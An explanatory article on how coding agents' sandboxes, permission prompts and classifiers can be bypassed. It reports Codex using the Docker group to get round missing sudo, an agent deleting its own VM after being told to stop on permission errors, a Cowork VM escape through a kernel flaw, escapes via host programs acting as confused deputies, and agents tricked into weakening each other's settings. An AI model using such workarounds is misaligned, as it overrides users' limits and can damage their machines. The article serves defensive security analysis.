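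### Why control of the Docker daemon amounts to root

On many developers' Linux machines, the Docker daemon is such a program. The docker command sends a request through a socket to the daemon, which runs as root and creates the containers. By default, only root and members of a group called "docker" can use the socket. Docker's installation guide warns that this group "grants root-level privileges to the user", a passage quoted by a commenter in thunderbong's Hacker News thread, *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*.

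The warning is needed because a caller can ask the daemon to mount any host folder in a new container, where processes may run as root. A user who cannot read a protected file directly can therefore read or change it from inside the container. The daemon accepts such requests by design, so there is no flaw to patch.

This misunderstanding is still common. HorseFreeGlue's *Stop Running Docker Containers as Root on Internet-Facing Hosts* (2026) recommends a service account without sudo, then adds that account to the docker group so that it can manage containers "without full root access". The article's other advice, to run the processes inside containers as an ordinary user, is sound. That setting limits what a program inside a container can do, but anyone who controls the daemon can start another container without it.

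Docker lets users decide whether to join the docker group, but Omarchy, a Linux distribution for developers, added them automatically in every version before 4.0.1. ilsoftware.it's *Omarchy, falla critica permette a qualsiasi processo di ottenere accesso root* reports that a researcher found the docker group on practically every program in the desktop session, including those unrelated to containers, because processes inherit group membership from the process that started them. On such a machine, a browser extension or an agent could have used root's rights without sudo, even if the user had never opened Docker. The researcher confirmed this by using the Docker daemon to read a file with information about the machine's passwords that could not be read the ordinary way.

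Two popular remedies are rootless mode and user-ID mapping. In rootless mode, the daemon runs under the developer's account, so an agent that controls it gets only the developer's rights. User-ID mapping, which one commenter in the thread recommends, does not restrict an agent that controls the daemon, because Docker lets the caller turn the mapping off for an individual container. On a Mac, controlling the daemon gives the agent root only inside Docker's virtual machine, and the risk depends on which folders that machine shares with the Mac.

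### How Codex got around the missing sudo

In 2026, a Codex user posted on X that the agent had changed protected settings on the user's computer without sudo. *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents* gives the fullest retelling. Codex was working in the background and needed administrator rights. It tried sudo and then run0, a newer alternative, but the system refused both. Codex noticed that the user's account was in the docker group, so it used the Docker daemon to mount the host's settings folder in a container and copied a backup over the live configuration. When asked afterwards, Codex said that sudo had been unavailable and that the group gave it equivalent access.

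In Shahin's version, Codex instead adds itself to the group. This is hard to believe because changing a group's membership requires root, so an agent that could do it would already have had the access it needed. Codex's own explanation, as quoted in the first retelling, also refers to access it already had. The developer had most likely granted root long before, perhaps just to avoid typing sudo before every Docker command.

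The episode is weak evidence of how often agents do this. It comes from one user's post, and a commenter on Hacker News calls it fake because the user did not publish the full log. Nothing in it is technically surprising, though, and any capable model's training data will have included information about the docker group.

Codex's usual limits were probably off as well. Another commenter assumes that the user had chosen the mode without approvals or a sandbox. The default sandbox limits both writing and network access, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. On Linux, the filter behind the network limit should also keep a command from connecting to Docker's socket. The limit on writing would not have been enough by itself, because Docker's daemon runs outside the sandbox and can write wherever root can, even when the request comes from a sandboxed command.

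People in the thread disagreed about whether Codex had done anything wrong. Some were pleased that an agent had found a way to finish its task, and one recalled using the same method on a company server, with his manager's permission, when somebody had forgotten to give him sudo. Others replied that being able to get around a restriction doesn't mean being allowed to. Much depends on the request. If the user had asked Codex to restore that backup, it achieved what the user wanted, even if the user would have objected to the method. But an agent that looks for a workaround whenever the system blocks it will also do so when it is following an instruction planted by an attacker.

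Written instructions are an unreliable remedy. One commenter had an agent add a rule to its instruction file to stop and report any permission error. Minutes later, the agent tried to grant itself a permission and deleted the virtual machine it was running on.

Shahin, who is building a product for this purpose, wants the harness to stop the agent from changing group memberships or gaining another user's rights. If the account was already in the group, Codex changed no membership, and its own processes never became root. It sent the daemon a request much like those developers routinely send, so a rule could catch it only by checking which host folders the new container would mount. Removing the account from the group is simpler, though programs that are already running keep the membership until they restart.

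### Root on the host, in a container and in a guest

Whether root is dangerous depends on which kernel recognises it and what that kernel controls.

| Where the agent has root | How the host's kernel treats the agent | What a kernel flaw would add |
|---|---|---|
| On the host | As root | Little, because the agent can already control the host |
| In a container without user-ID mapping | As root, within the container's capabilities, filters and mounts | Control of the host |
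| In a container with user-ID mapping | As an unprivileged account | Control of the host |
| In a virtual machine | As activity of the virtual machine, with no account of its own | Little, because the agent can already control the guest's kernel |

An agent with root access through sudo can switch off the firewall and hide what it has done. A sandbox or a separate account for the agent cannot be relied on if the agent can become root outside it. One commenter in the Hacker News thread doubts that root matters on a personal computer, since the agent can reach the valuable files without it. This is a fair criticism of people who think denying an agent sudo is enough.

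Root access can also make an agent's honest mistake much more damaging. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames Codex for wrecking a Linux server's basic system software and containers, and puts the cost at more than $10,000. Nobody has confirmed the account, but an agent without administrative access to the server could not have done this kind of damage.

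Developers on Linux often find that they need sudo to delete files a container wrote to a shared project folder. Without user-ID mapping, root in the container is also root on the host, so the host's root owns those files. Mapping prevents this but leaves the shared kernel exposed, and 2026 has been a bad year for Linux kernel bugs. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a flaw that a system from the security company XBOW found largely by itself. The flaw lets a user with the network administration capability, which many privileged containers have, become root. Kernel developers patched it in July.

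The same article cites a count by Depthfirst, another security company, of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign an identifier to almost any fix that might affect security, and most of those flaws would not help an agent escape a container. Still, an agent needs only one working flaw that the machine's owner has not yet patched. In a virtual machine, exploiting it would usually give the agent only root access to the guest, which some owners grant from the start.

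### Should an agent have sudo in a disposable virtual machine?

Companies that sell virtual machines for agents argue that an agent should have sudo inside one. rapidclaw's *Why We Give AI Agents sudo in a MicroVM, Not a Container* calls "sudo access" the scariest two words in the company's own advertising, but says a software-building agent has to install packages and start databases. Docker takes the same position. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, citing an August 2026 Docker article, reports that agents can run anything inside Docker Sandboxes, including sudo, so there is no list of allowed commands for an attacker to get around. Alderson, who mentions no product to sell, also recommends throwaway virtual machines for agents that need Docker. He restores each one from a saved snapshot, which takes seconds on a fast computer.

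An agent that starts as an ordinary user in the guest may still become root through a flaw, and a designer who counts on that not happening can make serious mistakes. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) describes such a case. Claude Cowork ran each local session under an unprivileged account with a seccomp filter, but its virtual machine also had the Mac's entire file system mounted, with write access, where only guest root could see it.

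Researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder to a fresh session and sent a short message. The agent created a user namespace to reach a recently disclosed flaw in the guest's kernel, then used the flaw to become guest root. It could then read and write files all over the Mac with the logged-in user's rights. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people had been running local sessions. Anthropic closed the report without a fix. The latest version avoids the problem by running sessions in the cloud by default, but people who run the agent locally remain exposed.

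Cowork's hypervisor did not fail here, because the whole disk was already shared with the guest. Only the agent's lack of root access in the guest kept it from reaching the disk. Anthropic could hardly have shared the disk this way if it had planned to give the agent sudo.

The case against sudo is that root makes every remaining mistake easier to exploit, and the owner can no longer trust the guest's own firewall and logs. *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports two flaws in Docker Sandboxes that could let code in the guest reach host files or sockets outside the shared project folder. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, and nobody had reported attacks that used them.

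Deleting the virtual machine does not undo everything either. Docker Sandboxes lets code in the guest authenticate connections through the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the developer's login keys. The code cannot copy the keys, but it can use them while it runs, for example to change a remote repository. Docker's shared store of agent skills also outlasts the session, so one sandbox can save something there that another can load.

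Giving an agent sudo in a virtual machine is sensible if the machine serves only that agent, the machine is deleted afterwards, and the host would be safe even if the agent had started as root. Withholding sudo is still worthwhile when a task does not need it, because the agent then has to find an extra flaw to become root. However, withholding it does not make up for sharing too much of the host with the guest.

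### Installing one package under five arrangements

Suppose a project will not build because a system library for connecting to a database is missing. With sudo on the host, the agent can install it in seconds. The package manager downloads the package, puts its files in system folders and runs its installation scripts, all as root. This is usually safe if the package comes from the distribution's own repository. But if injected text has led the agent to add an attacker's repository first, the attacker's script runs as root on the developer's computer. Even a legitimate package may replace a library that other programs depend on.

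A sudo rule that allows only the package manager's install command can still amount to full root access. Many package managers accept a file on disk in place of a package name, so the agent could build a package whose installation script runs any command as root. A rule that allows installing only one named library, with no other options, is much safer. But to write that rule, the developer has to know which library the agent will need, and could just as well install it.

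In the third arrangement, somebody lists the library in the file that describes a container image, a build process installs it as root, and the agent later starts from the finished image as an ordinary user. This suits a team that gives agents the same kind of work every day, and it works with OpenShell, which refuses root. If the agent needs a library that the image lacks, it has to stop until somebody rebuilds the image. A person should also check any changes the agent proposes to the file that describes the image, because the build runs them as root.

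A broker lets the agent continue without giving it root. It is a small service outside the agent's boundary that performs one fixed operation, here installing a package from an approved list. The agent sends a package name. The broker checks it against the list, builds the package manager's command from settings the agent cannot change, and returns the result. Unlike a program started through sudo, the broker does not run as a child of the agent's process, so it does not inherit the agent's working directory, open files or terminal. It also works when the agent has the no_new_privs flag set, because the agent's process never gains privileges.

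The broker should install the package in the agent's container or virtual machine rather than on the host, so that a bad package on the list cannot damage the host. The broker is only as safe as the requests it accepts. The Docker daemon also carries out privileged operations for callers without root, but it lets them choose the host folders, the account and the program to run. A broker that gradually gained options for custom repositories, package files and extra arguments would give its callers similar control. Even a strict broker takes effort to write and maintain, and that effort is easier to justify for a company with many agents than for one developer.

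An agent with root in its virtual machine can run the package manager itself. It can try several libraries and, if one breaks the system, start again from a snapshot without asking anybody. Guest root is the most practical arrangement when nobody knows in advance what a project needs. However, a malicious installation script also gains root in the guest, along with the project's files and any credentials and connections the guest has. Once the agent has found the right library, the developer can add it to an image so that later sessions don't need root.

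## How do permission grants widen or narrow the boundary?

A permission grant can leave the sandbox boundary unchanged, widen it or suspend it, depending on what the approved command needs. For example, an agent may ask to install a package, and the developer clicks "yes". If the sandbox already permits everything the command needs, the agent gains no new access. If the command needs a server that the sandbox blocks, the approval adds that server to what the agent may use. If the command cannot work in the sandbox at all, it runs with the developer's full rights. The prompts for these cases look similar. In Claude Code, the prompt for a command that will run outside the sandbox is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" instead of "Bash command".

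### Grants that enlarge the boundary

A grant inside the boundary can be broad without much danger to the host. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs nearly all sandboxed commands without asking for permission. The agent could still ruin the project, but the mode doesn't give it access to any more files or servers.

A grant that widens the boundary usually outlasts the command that prompted it. If a user makes a folder writable for one build tool, every later sandboxed command can write there too. If the user approves a network host with a plain "yes", Claude Code allows it for the rest of the session. Choosing "don't ask again" saves a rule for future sessions. That rule also covers Claude Code's web-fetching tool, and a rule written for the web-fetching tool also opens the host to shell commands. Access is narrower in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place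 of the user. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, and an approval opens them only while that command runs.

Approving even one server can give an agent a lot of access. Anthropic let Claude Cowork's virtual machine connect to the Anthropic API because the product needs it. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was on its list of approved servers. Anthropic now treats approving a server as granting everything that server can do, and its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

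Rules can also narrow what the agent may do, but they do so more reliably when they deny file paths than when they deny commands. Claude Code adds denied file paths to the sandbox's limits, so the kernel enforces them on every sandboxed command. A rule that denies a command only checks the command's text, so it can miss the same program when the agent starts it by its full path or through another shell. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary.

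### Retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox

If a project's tests try to write to a cache folder that the sandbox protects, the write fails and Claude sees the error. Claude may then request the same command again, with a parameter that makes the harness run it without the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the user's permission mode determines who approves this retry in an interactive terminal session.

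| Permission mode in Claude Code | Who approves the unsandboxed retry |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user |
| Accept edits, which also approves file changes in the project | The user |
| Auto | A classifier, which is a separate model that judges the command |
| Don't ask | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses the retry |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, because the retry runs without a prompt |

In plan mode, Claude explores the project and proposes changes before making any. This mode follows one of these patterns, depending on which other modes are available.

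In bypass mode, the agent can leave the sandbox by requesting to. Auto mode affects more people because it is the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, on every Anthropic plan. The sandbox remains off by default, so a new user who changes no settings has neither an operating-system boundary nor routine prompts, and depends mainly on the classifier.

### How a standing rule can suspend the sandbox

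Now suppose the user works in Manual mode and, when the tests first run, chooses "don't ask again". Claude Code saves a rule that approves the test command, with any arguments, in every future session in that repository. The user probably doesn't realise that this rule also lets the agent retry the command outside the sandbox without another prompt. Because the agent can edit the tests, it can write code that fails in the sandbox and then run it with the user's full rights.

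Rules for programs that run other programs are broader still. A rule that lets the environment tool devbox run anything also lets it run a command that deletes the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, and Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

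Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules because they would let the commands most able to cause damage skip the classifier. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A user can also add a rule that requires a prompt whenever a command is to be retried outside the sandbox. That rule overrides any matching allow rule and applies even in auto and bypass modes.

### Excluded commands and Docker

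Some tools, such as Docker, never work in the sandbox. A user can add them to a list of excluded commands, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox from the start, with no file or network limits. Excluded commands still go through the permission rules, so in Manual mode the user normally sees a prompt unless an allow rule covers the command.

If the list excludes every Docker command from the sandbox, the agent controls the Docker daemon, which on many Linux machines amounts to root access on the host. Anthropic suggests a narrower entry, such as one for Docker Compose, which starts containers from a description in a project file. This excludes fewer commands, but the agent can write that file and choose which host folders it mounts. Someone who reviews only the command at the prompt would not see the mounts.

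Claude Code runs a chain of commands outside the sandbox only if every command in it is on the exclusion list. A script that starts Docker internally does not match the Docker entry, and command lines that change folder or redirect output to a file stay sandboxed. These checks stop an agent from attaching an arbitrary command to an excluded one, but they do not restrict what an excluded tool does once it is running. Anthropic therefore recommends that when a tool needs only one more folder or server, users allow that folder or server in the sandbox instead of excluding the tool.

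### Turning the retry off

In strict sandbox mode, Claude Code ignores requests to retry a command outside the sandbox. Excluded commands still run outside it, and other commands can too if the sandbox fails to start. To confine every command, a user must also empty the exclusion list and turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

If a Git merge needs to replace a file that the sandbox protects, such as one of the agent's own skill files, the merge fails. When retries outside the sandbox are allowed, Claude may offer to run the merge there. A user who agrees lets the merge finish, but also lets it change instructions that the agent will follow later. In strict mode, which turns off these retries, the user has to run the merge in another terminal. This takes longer but gives them a reason to look at what the merge changes.

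Anthropic compares Claude Code with the original version of Claude Cowork to show what strict mode adds. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to make an exception. The first Cowork design ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no outside process could let a command run outside it. By the standard of strict separation, a boundary is only as strong as the judgement of any person or model that the agent can ask to suspend it.

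### Codex's approval policies

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what commands can reach (the sandbox mode) and when Codex must stop and ask the user (the approval policy). Under the default policy, "on-request", Codex works freely in the project and asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. The "untrusted" policy adds prompts inside the boundary, because Codex must ask before running any command it doesn't recognise as a safe read. A "granular" policy lets the user answer some kinds of request while Codex automatically rejects others.

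Under the "never" policy, Codex does what it can within the sandbox and cannot ask for more access. Claude Code's bypass mode has a similar-sounding name but nearly the opposite effect on the boundary, because it automatically grants an unsandboxed retry. The closest match in Claude Code is the don't-ask mode with the sandbox on and no exclusions or allow rules that could let a command run outside it. Codex also has a separate full-access option, which OpenAI advises against, that removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

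Codex can also send approval requests to a reviewer model. The reviewer receives only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, and checks whether they could leak data, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy something. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

### What the approval figures measure

In Anthropic's earlier usage data, people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates don't measure how often people made mistakes, because that depends on which requests deserved refusal. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and three of them are harmful. A user who refuses only those three and a user who refuses three harmless ones both have a 97% approval rate, but the second user has approved every harmful request.

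Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking. The evidence is suggestive at best, since people may reject a safe plan because they want the feature built differently, and most single commands give them nothing to object to. The 84% drop in prompts with the sandbox also doesn't show whether people judged the remaining requests any better.

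A controlled study comes closer to measuring errors. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

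This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests among many routine ones. It probably overstates how often developers would miss them on a real project, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code or credentials of their own to lose. The commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier for a classifier to recognise than the ambiguous requests that come up in real work.

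### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Harmless built-in tools and edits inside the project do not need its approval. For most other actions, it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and removes tool results so that instructions injected through a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons about the case before making the final decision. After a refusal, the agent normally looks for a safer approach. Claude Code involves the user again after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

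Anthropic tested this pipeline on 52 overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help but went further than the user had authorised. It caught about 83% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model.

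In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier missed 5.7% of a separate set of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

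In a later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, without auto mode, so the evaluation is much stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness.

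Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested. This does not prove that auto mode caused the difference, because people may choose different modes for different work.

### Expert judgement and repeated approval

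The best argument for asking a person is that the person knows things the classifier does not. A developer may know that a database with "test" in its name holds real customer records, or that a job on a shared computer belongs to a colleague. Anthropic originally relied on prompts in Claude Code because most users were developers who could read shell commands and judge the risk. It did not expect the same of office workers who use Cowork, so it gave that product a fixed boundary. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a careful reviewer, and still recommends human review of risky changes to production systems.

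Expertise helps only if the person applies it to the request in front of them. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch the agent's overall direction instead of judging each step. This can catch an agent that drifts off task, but it is less useful against a single command that steals a key before anyone can react.

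NVIDIA's red team objects to reusing saved approvals to reduce prompts. It says that a dangerous action outside the boundary should need new approval each time, because an attacker can later exploit an approval given for a legitimate purpose. For example, if a user lets the agent edit a shell start-up file once and the harness saves that approval, an injected instruction can later make the agent add a malicious command to the same file without the user being asked.

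NVIDIA acknowledges that asking every time could make habituation worse. It proposes making such requests rare by letting the agent work freely in the project, use a short list of approved exceptions and ask only for unforeseen needs. This uses a person's attention better than a prompt for every command, but it works only if the boundary suits the project. If ordinary builds keep hitting the limits, users will either approve requests by habit or turn the limits off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in bypass mode.

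### Who may change the rules?

Claude Code reads settings from the user, the project's files and an organisation's administrator. The project's files are the least trustworthy, because an attacker may have written them. Claude Code ignores project settings that would start a session in auto or bypass mode, but by default it accepts some others that loosen the sandbox, including those that exclude commands from it.

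Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let Claude Code act on untrusted project files before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded project could define a hook that ran at start-up, before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. Answering "yes" is therefore also a large permission grant, because it allows the project's own settings to take effect.

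An administrator can require the sandbox, turn off unsandboxed retries and disable auto and bypass modes. If the administrator turns off retries, recent versions of Claude Code also ignore project settings that loosen the sandbox. Developers cannot reverse an on-or-off setting, but they can add entries to lists. The administrator can lock the lists of network hosts and readable folders, but not the lists of writable folders and commands excluded from the sandbox. Developers can usually also type a command themselves and run it outside the sandbox. These gaps are reasonable if the aim is to restrain the agent and hostile projects, since developers can open an ordinary terminal anyway.

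Codex also has administrator requirements, which override a user's instructions to the reviewer model and can restrict who or what may review requests. NVIDIA goes further and calls for company-wide prohibitions that no user can override with an approval. It also says an agent should never be able to change its own configuration files, even with permission. Claude Code's sandbox partly meets this requirement. No allow rule can lift its protection of those files, but the protection doesn't cover commands that run outside the sandbox.

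### Mandatory access control for agent tools

Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets limits that ordinary users and programs cannot override. SELinux applies this idea to Linux processes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent's tools with a system called SEAgent. The paper uses "privilege escalation" more broadly than operating-system engineers do, to mean any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs.

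In SEAgent, each tool has labels that record whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether the tool's output is private or trustworthy. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between the user, agents and tools, and checks it against its policies before each tool call. One policy blocks a sensitive action if unfiltered outside content came earlier in the chain. For example, if a text message contains an instruction to uninstall an app, SEAgent can block the uninstall tool because the path began with the message, without having to recognise the wording as malicious.

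No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the researchers' tests on two sets of prompt injection attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.82% against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On tasks that needed two tools, it made 71% of the tool calls correctly, compared with 79% for the unprotected agent.

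The perfect score depends on correct labels and on policies written for these types of attack. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The labels cannot change during a task. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy covers, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advised denying by default. The researchers demonstrated protection against a confused deputy, a trusted agent that a less trusted one tricks into using its rights, in only one case study. Both wrongly blocked tasks had used Wikipedia, and the researchers suggest labelling it as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

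A coding agent would be harder to control with tool labels, because most of its work goes through one shell tool. If the shell is labeled as sensitive execution, the policy against outside content could block every command after the agent reads a web page. A milder label would let dangerous commands through along with harmless ones. SEAgent also cannot track what a program does after the shell starts it, so the agent would still need an operating-system boundary.

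Some SEAgent policies can prompt the user for approval instead of blocking an action. If the user chooses to always allow that pattern of action, this adds a permanent exception that overrides the existing policies. An organisation that wants these policies to be mandatory would have to remove the always-allow option or reserve it for administrators.

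## How can an agent affect the host without breaking the boundary?

An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still write files that host programs later read, and it can send requests to services outside the sandbox. If a host program executes one of those files, or a service carries out a harmful request, the agent has affected the host even though the kernel and hypervisor enforced every rule correctly.

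### The confused deputy

Norman Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out time on a shared computer let its customers use a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same folder. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records.

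A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of somebody who has fewer. Hardy's compiler acted for both the company and the customer, and it could not indicate whose permission it was relying on when it opened a file. He argued that a caller should hand over the right to use a file together with its name, which a customer without that right could not do.

With a coding agent, the deputy may be the developer's editor, a Git tool or a background service. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, compares this to PowerShell, a Windows command shell that runs a profile script whenever it starts. An ordinary program can edit the script, and if the user later opens PowerShell as an administrator, the edited script runs with administrator rights without further action by the attacker. Coding agents have similar opportunities in most projects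 because their job is to write files.

### Host programs that run the agent's files

Researchers at Pillar Security, which sells monitoring software for AI tools, found several such deputies on developers' machines. Their report, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), describes seven ways around the protections in Codex, Gemini CLI and two code editors with built-in agents (Cursor and Google's Antigravity).

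| What the agent could do | Product | What acted on it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Python interpreter in a project | Cursor | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Keep Git's settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Cursor | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Write a hook into a Claude settings file | Cursor | The editor itself | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Write an editor task | Antigravity | The editor itself | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
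| Send requests to Docker's control socket | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The Docker daemon | Fixed |
| Give a "safe" Git command harmful arguments | Codex | Codex's list of safe commands | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Use macOS features that the sandbox profile had not blocked | Antigravity | macOS | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

The first five involve a confused deputy. In the Python case, the project had a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of the Python interpreter. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox and identified the interpreters it found by running them. The agent could write to the project folder, so it could change the interpreter, and the extension then ran it with the developer's rights.

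In the hook case, Cursor ran hooks that a project defined in a settings file for another product, Claude. Versions before 3.0.0 ran them without separate approval when an agent finished its turn, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An agent could write the hook, end its turn and have its commands run in the user's account. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, blames compatibility features and workflow automation for such openings.

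The other two findings are mistakes in the rules themselves. Codex treated a Git command as safe because its name suggested it only displayed information, but some of its arguments could make changes. Antigravity's Seatbelt profile allowed everything by default and then listed exceptions, so its developers had to think of every dangerous feature in macOS. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, calls this kind of profile more a suggestion than a restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against allowing access by default in 1975.

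The vendors' fixes and OpenAI's bounty are good evidence that the flaws were real. Google lowered the severity of its two flaws because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That makes an attack less likely, but developers often download unfamiliar repositories, and an agent reads far more of the text in them than a person would. Pillar's findings don't show how often attackers have actually used these routes.

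#### Protecting configuration files

The most direct remedy is to deny the agent write access to files that host programs execute or use as configuration, as Claude Code and Codex already do for some files. However, it is hard to list every such file. For example, Cursor's rules protected Git's settings only at their usual path, but Git allows a project to keep them elsewhere. The Git extension then read the settings from an unprotected location and ran a helper program named in them.

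Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent wherever possible. If the editor's extensions run inside the agent's container or virtual machine, they have no extra rights for the agent to exploit. They also want the user to explicitly approve any file the agent creates or changes that can start a program. This depends on the user recognising what the file does, which is difficult when a long settings file contains a single command.

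Running only the agent in a virtual machine does not solve the problem. If the developer opens the shared project in an editor on the host, the editor may run the agent's tasks and interpreters there.

### When two agents share a project

Another agent can also be the deputy. Kaplan tested Claude Code and Codex, which many developers use side by side in one project. When asked directly to weaken its own settings, each agent generally refused or was blocked by its sandbox, but each would weaken the other's settings.

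Kaplan first put the instructions for both agents into one file, but the agents detected the plan and refused. The attack worked after Kaplan split the instructions between the two files that the products load automatically, so that each agent saw only the part about the other. The changed settings could take effect when the developer next started the second agent. Kaplan gives no success rates, and credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with demonstrating the same kind of attack earlier.

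Neither sandbox prevented this, because each product protected its own settings and treated the other's as ordinary project files. Claude Code now ignores project settings that would start a session without permission checks, so part of Kaplan's attack should no longer work. However, by default it still accepts project settings that exclude commands from the sandbox, and Codex's list of protected folders does not include Claude Code's.

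Both products let an administrator keep important settings outside the project, where project files cannot override them. The administrator has to do this for every agent that works on untrusted code, because even a well-protected agent can change the settings of a less protected one.

### Settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

The harness can also be the deputy, in which case an attacker may not need the agent. In the flaws described earlier, Claude Code acted on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who had downloaded a repository just to review a proposed change could trigger an attacker's hook without giving the model a task.

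The fix was to stop the harness from reading or running the project's configuration until the user has answered. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Deferred loading lets the user refuse, but the user must decide before the agent has done any work. If the agent later adds a hook to a folder the user has already trusted, the user's decision did not take that hook into account. The settings therefore still need protection from the agent.

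### What Claude Cowork keeps inside its virtual machine

An agent's effect on the host can depend heavily on what the host shares with it, as in Claude Cowork. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine, using Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Cowork mounted the user's chosen folder and a settings folder in the virtual machine, and that "nothing else on the host is visible."

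Only two of the six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the guest's kernel. The hypervisor has to be outside, and the host can limit which folders it shares before the guest is involved. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says the virtual machine itself enforces network filtering, system call limits and a separate account for each session. An agent with root access in the guest may be able to remove these protections.

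Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the part that communicates with the model and carries out its requests, onto the host. When everything ran in the guest, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. With the loop on the host, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Commands and code written by the model still run in the guest and return an error if the virtual machine is down.

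Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the guest, where they were hard to audit and could break when the virtual machine was updated. Some could not work there at all because they needed programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and administrators can disable them.

Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. This is reasonable for shell commands, but Cowork's tools for reading and writing files and fetching web pages now run on the host, where the application's own permission checks limit what they can access. A mistake in those checks could expose files without a failure of the hypervisor. The design is easier to use, but more software on the host now acts on the agent's behalf.

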